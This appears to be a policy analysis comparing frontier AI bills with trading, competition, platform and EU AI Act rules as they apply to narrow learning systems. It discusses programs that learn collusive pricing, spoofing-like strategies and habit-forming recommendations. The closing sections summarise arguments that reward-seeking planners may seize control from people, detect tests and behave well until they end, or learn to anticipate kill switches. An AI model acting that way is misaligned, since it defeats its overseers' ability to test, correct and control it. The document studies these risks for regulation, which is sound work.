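By early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier proposals before it, which *The strongest AI bills yet* compares (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, was still a discussion draft, following an outline that its sponsors released in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI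 Safety Legislation*, 2026). All three are about advanced AI, and Schiff's announcement, distributed by Targeted News Service, describes the target as the most advanced and most dangerous development.

One proposal in the SAFE draft, to make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, would suit narrow systems very well. If such a rule covered pricing programs, a shop's customers could use it against the developer of a program that had learned to keep prices high.

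The FRONTIER Act also covers only some kinds of harm. Under its July text, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or theft without human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition of property excludes "the loss of value of equity", so a crash that cut share values by $500 billion would not count as property damage. A thousand small overcharges a second would not qualify either, because they aren't a single incident.

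The July text also allows the regulator to raise the thresholds but not lower them. The regulator must consider more efficient training methods, but these usually let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, which would be a reason to lower the thresholds.

### Seventeen orders of magnitude

The table of the price-setter that Calvano and colleagues studied has only 3,375 entries. If learning takes 2 million periods and each period takes about 50 operations, training takes 10⁸ operations. Similar rough estimates are possible for two other learners:

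| System | Assumptions | Training operations | Shortfall from 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-setter | 2 million periods, 50 operations each | 10⁸ | 17 orders of magnitude |
| Simulated trader, longest run | 50 billion periods, 100 operations each | 5 × 10¹² | About 12 |
| Sokoban network that learned to plan | 250 million steps, 400 million operations each | 10¹⁷ | 8 |

The conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten. Training one price-setter takes about 10⁸ operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. To use 10²⁵ operations, someone would have to train 10¹⁷ price-setters, or roughly 12 million for every person alive.

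Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because one low enough to cover the price-setter would also cover a student's statistics homework. The harm a narrow system could do depends mostly on what it controls. The same small program could set prices for one corner shop or for every petrol station in a country, and its training computation would be the same in both cases.

These laws only partly cover products built around a language model. If the supermarket chain from the earlier example has a frontier model negotiate with its suppliers, the model's developer has duties under these laws, but the supermarket mostly doesn't. The developer's catastrophe plan is unlikely to address problems such as late payments to a cheese-maker. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that the June federal draft left most companies that deploy AI outside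 its direct scope.

### What already covers narrow systems

Several older or more specialised rules apply however little computation a program needed:

| Rule | Trigger | Main requirement or test |
|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, the EU's main securities-trading law, and its technical standards | A program decides an order's timing, price or size with little or no human involvement | Testing, order limits, live monitoring and a way to cancel all orders at once |
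| US market access rule | A broker trades directly on an exchange or lets customers do so through it | Automatic checks for credit limits, duplicates and mistaken prices or sizes |
| US market-wide circuit breakers | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | A 15-minute halt at each of the first two levels (except late in the day), and closure at the third |
| EU Digital Services Act | A platform uses a recommender; the main duties start at 45 million monthly EU users | Disclosure of the main ranking criteria; for large platforms, risk assessment, audits and a feed without profiling |
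| EU and US competition law | Firms agree or knowingly coordinate | Proof of an agreement or, in the EU, a "concerted practice" |
| California's 2025 law on pricing software, AB 325 | Two or more users share a pricing method that uses competitors' data | Proof of a conspiracy, or of coercion to adopt the recommended price |
| EU AI Act's high-risk list | The intended use is on the list | Risk management, accuracy tests, records and human oversight |

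These triggers mostly depend on what a system does, so a firm can't escape them by using a smaller model. But their requirements are less well suited to strategies a system learns.

### Rules against faults

The MiFID II standards are the most detailed of the trading rules. A firm must test its system with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also make sure that a program doesn't behave "in an unintended manner" or contribute to disorderly trading.

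In principle, unintended behaviour could include a learned strategy. But if a firm had used the trading programs that learned to hold back their orders in the quiet market simulated by Dou and colleagues, it would have had little reason to report a problem. Each order would have been small, valid and profitable, and the firm intended to make a profit. The standards don't require the firm to test the program against other traders that adapt, which would have revealed the strategy.

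The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted six months after the 2010 flash crash, is narrower. It is good at stopping runaway orders like those of Knight Capital, which paid $12 million in the first case under the rule. But a program that spoofed the market with orders inside its credit limit could pass all the automatic error checks.

Circuit breakers work whatever the cause of a fall, so nobody has to decide in an emergency whether a program is an agent. Separate limits for single shares pause trading when a price moves too far from its recent average. Neither measure affects a program that keeps prices slightly too high for years.

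An unusually explicit rule on feedback in the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will return as inputs. Engineers could comply by checking how a system's outputs alter its data, without asking whether the system would find another way to get its reward if they blocked the old one.

### Intent and agreement

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with intent to cancel before the trade goes through. That definition fits Navinder Sarao, who planned his fake orders, but not a Q-learning trader so well, because the program's table contains estimates of profit and no plan to cancel orders. The CFTC's guidance says that even recklessness isn't enough for spoofing. Prosecutors would therefore need to find a person who knew what the program was doing, and the firm's best defence might be that nobody had checked the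 program's behaviour.

Competition law has a similar difficulty with proving agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, much like an employee, so a company can't blame its software for carrying out a cartel. But that rule applies only when a cartel exists. If two firms separately buy programs that learn to punish price cuts, there may be no communication between them to prove.

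Courts have been cautious even where firms used the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. Each hotel had its own contract with the supplier, and the court didn't accept that those contracts restrained trade.

California's law, in force since January 2026, makes such cases easier to bring because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts tending to rule out independent action. New York has banned landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents through software that pools several owners' data. Both laws address pricing through a shared supplier, which laboratory evidence suggests is one of the more likely routes to collusion. They do not cover the case Calvano and colleagues simulated, in which each firm has its own program and watches public prices.

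In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed a way to establish liability without proving an agreement between sellers. The law would ban certain pricing algorithms, and investigators would identify them by reading the code or by feeding data into the program and recording the prices it sets. The second method would give legal force to an intervention test. It would face the same disputes over what a forced price cut proves, and it would miss sellers that keep prices high without any threat of retaliation.

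### Rules that turn on effects

A rule can also forbid a result, however it came about. The EU's rules on market abuse cover orders that are likely to give a misleading signal or fix a price at an artificial level, and regulators can impose fines without proving intent. Regulators could probably act against the simulated traders that learned to inflate bubbles, if they could show that the programs had made the price artificial. It would be harder to act against traders that merely kept their orders small, because a small order doesn't obviously mislead anyone.

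The supermarket's late payments are a simpler case. An EU directive from 2019 requires large buyers of food to pay smaller suppliers within 30 days for perishable goods and 60 days for the rest. A renegotiator that learned to pay after 90 days would break that rule on the 31st or 61st day. The supplier could recognize the breach without knowing that a program had chosen the delay, or why.

For recommenders, the Digital Services Act comes closest to covering learned strategy. It requires the largest platforms to assess how their recommenders could harm public debate, health or users' well-being, and to reduce those risks. The European Commission can demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including its personalised recommender, broke the law. The Commission didn't need to show that the recommender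 had learned to make users form a habit.

The Commission could ask a platform to compare a short-sighted recommender with a far-sighted one, as described earlier, but the Act doesn't require platforms to run that comparison unasked. A platform that measures toxic posts and time spent could file a thorough risk assessment and still not know whether its system gives up clicks now to change people's tastes later.

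The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, which has applied since February 2025, reaches further than its high-risk rules. It covers manipulation whose objective or effect is to seriously distort people's decisions and harm them. The Commission's guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it. An investigator would still have to prove significant harm, and the field experiments on news feeds show that the measurable effects can be small and short-lived.

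The United States came close to adopting a rule of this kind for finance. In July 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to test any technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, identify where it put the firm's interests ahead of the investors', and remove the conflict. The proposal covered anything from a neural network to a simple formula. If an app had learned to send notifications that made its customers trade too often, the firm would have had to find out and stop it. Critics objected that the definition was so broad it could cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

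### What the high-risk list leaves out

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and border control. It leaves out trading, ordinary retail pricing, stock ordering and most recommenders. A few entries are close to these omitted uses, such as insurance pricing, which is listed only for life and health insurance.

Some omissions matter more for large-scale harm. The list covers credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the faulty filter that refused 10 million card payments a day wouldn't be high-risk under that entry. For electricity, the list covers "safety components". A program that trades a fleet of grid batteries for profit probably isn't one, because its purpose isn't to protect the grid, but it might be able to cause a blackout.

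Other laws fill part of these gaps. EU banks and payment firms must test their computer systems and report serious incidents. The EU's rules for wholesale energy markets forbid manipulation and require controls on algorithmic trading, so the battery program would still face some regulation. The AI Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, which excludes the fixed-rule programs behind many accidents.

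The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties even for the listed systems, until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

### Kill switches at the Bank of England

The Bank of England has moved towards treating AI agents as a problem for the whole financial system. In June 2026 its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, told central bankers in Portugal to expect more surprises. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the length of the software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months by 2024. A few days later, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering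 ways to shut off trading systems.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It also warns that common technologies and suppliers are tying financial firms more closely together. These agents are products of advances in frontier AI, so the concern is mostly about general-purpose models doing financial jobs. A market-wide switch would still affect the simpler programs trading beside them.

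European trading firms already need a way to cancel their own orders. A switch that turned off AI trading programs across a whole market would deal with a crash in which every firm's program is working as designed and no single firm has a reason to stop. But it would also remove the programs' buying. Suppose traders want to sell 9,000 contracts and buy 10,000. If AI programs account for 7,000 of the sales and 6,000 of the purchases, turning them off leaves 2,000 to sell and 4,000 to buy, and the price should hold. If they account for 2,000 of the sales and 8,000 of the purchases, it leaves 7,000 to sell and only 2,000 to buy. Whoever controls the switch would need to know within seconds which case applied, and regulators lack data on which traders use which algorithms.

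People can also act early when they expect a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused the stock market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after 7%. Regulators suspended the breaker after it closed the market twice in four days. Many observers thought it had made things worse, because investors hurried to sell before they were locked in. A learning program whose simulator included a kill switch could discover the same tactic. Keeping the trigger unpredictable might reduce this, but it would make the market harder for everyone else to understand.

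### Should frontier rules reach further?

There is a good case for leaving frontier rules as they are. The systems most likely to have strategic awareness are general-purpose models, and a few companies build the strongest ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that these companies should write and publish safety frameworks. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Obernolte's office, argues that linking the duties to heavy spending on AI spares smaller firms needless red tape. A duty on every program that learns would also overwhelm the regulator with filings about products such as heating controls.

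Specialist regulators have their own advantages. The CFTC could identify the account behind every E-mini trade in 2010, and a competition authority can demand a firm's emails. An AI regulator with no experience of electricity bidding might not recognise a suspiciously high bid.

This division of labour is weak because a learned strategy can span several overseers' areas. An energy regulator might examine the battery program's bids and find each one lawful. The grid operator might confirm that enough reserve power was available on an average evening. If the owner also held financial contracts linked to the electricity price, a financial regulator might see a sensible hedge. The harmful strategy could combine all three, charging the batteries to create a shortage that makes the contracts pay off. Nobody in this arrangement is responsible for running the program in a simulation of the power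 grid and both markets at once.

Within finance, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks across different kinds of firm. There is much less oversight that spans finance, energy, transport and online platforms. This gap seems real, though nobody has documented a learning program exploiting it. Frontier thresholds would be a poor way to close it, because each program could be trillions of times too small to meet them. Giving sector regulators a shared right to obtain and test copies of programs would be more useful, and would also help them investigate accidents that involve no strategic behaviour.

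### Regulating planners by capability

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose deciding which systems to regulate by how they work. They focus on long-term planning agents, which choose between plans by how well each serves a goal over a long period. A system that pursues reward, and predicts that people might one day withhold it, has an incentive to take control away from them. This argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning.

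They argue that tests can't show that a sufficiently capable planner is safe. A system that detects a test can behave well until the test is over, and a test that gives the system a real chance to escape human control is itself dangerous. So they would forbid developers to build such systems and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Rules based on a system's planning horizon and objective would target the source of the danger more closely than rules based on computation. For a narrow system, both properties are also fairly easy to inspect. The owner can usually state the discount factor, the reward and the permitted actions on a single page, which nobody can do for a language model.

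The difficult part is "sufficiently capable". A rule based on horizon alone would needlessly cover Kuaishou's program, which has a long horizon but controls very little. Cohen and colleagues avoid that by covering only planners with dangerous capabilities. Regulators would then have to estimate what resources such capabilities require, and the obvious resource to measure is computation. A price-setting system would again be far below the threshold. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent human extinction, the risk Cohen and colleagues address, but such a rule would not prevent overcharging or blackouts.

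The proposal could also affect many more products now than it would have in 2024. AI companies have since used reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks, and customers pay for that ability. A ban would need to set a limit on task length in clock time, since one step can last a second or a day.

Developers can also produce planning without declaring it, as happened with the Sokoban network. A declared discount factor of zero would not rule out foresight either, because a firm that keeps whichever version of a program earns the most over a year can still select for it, as in population-based training.
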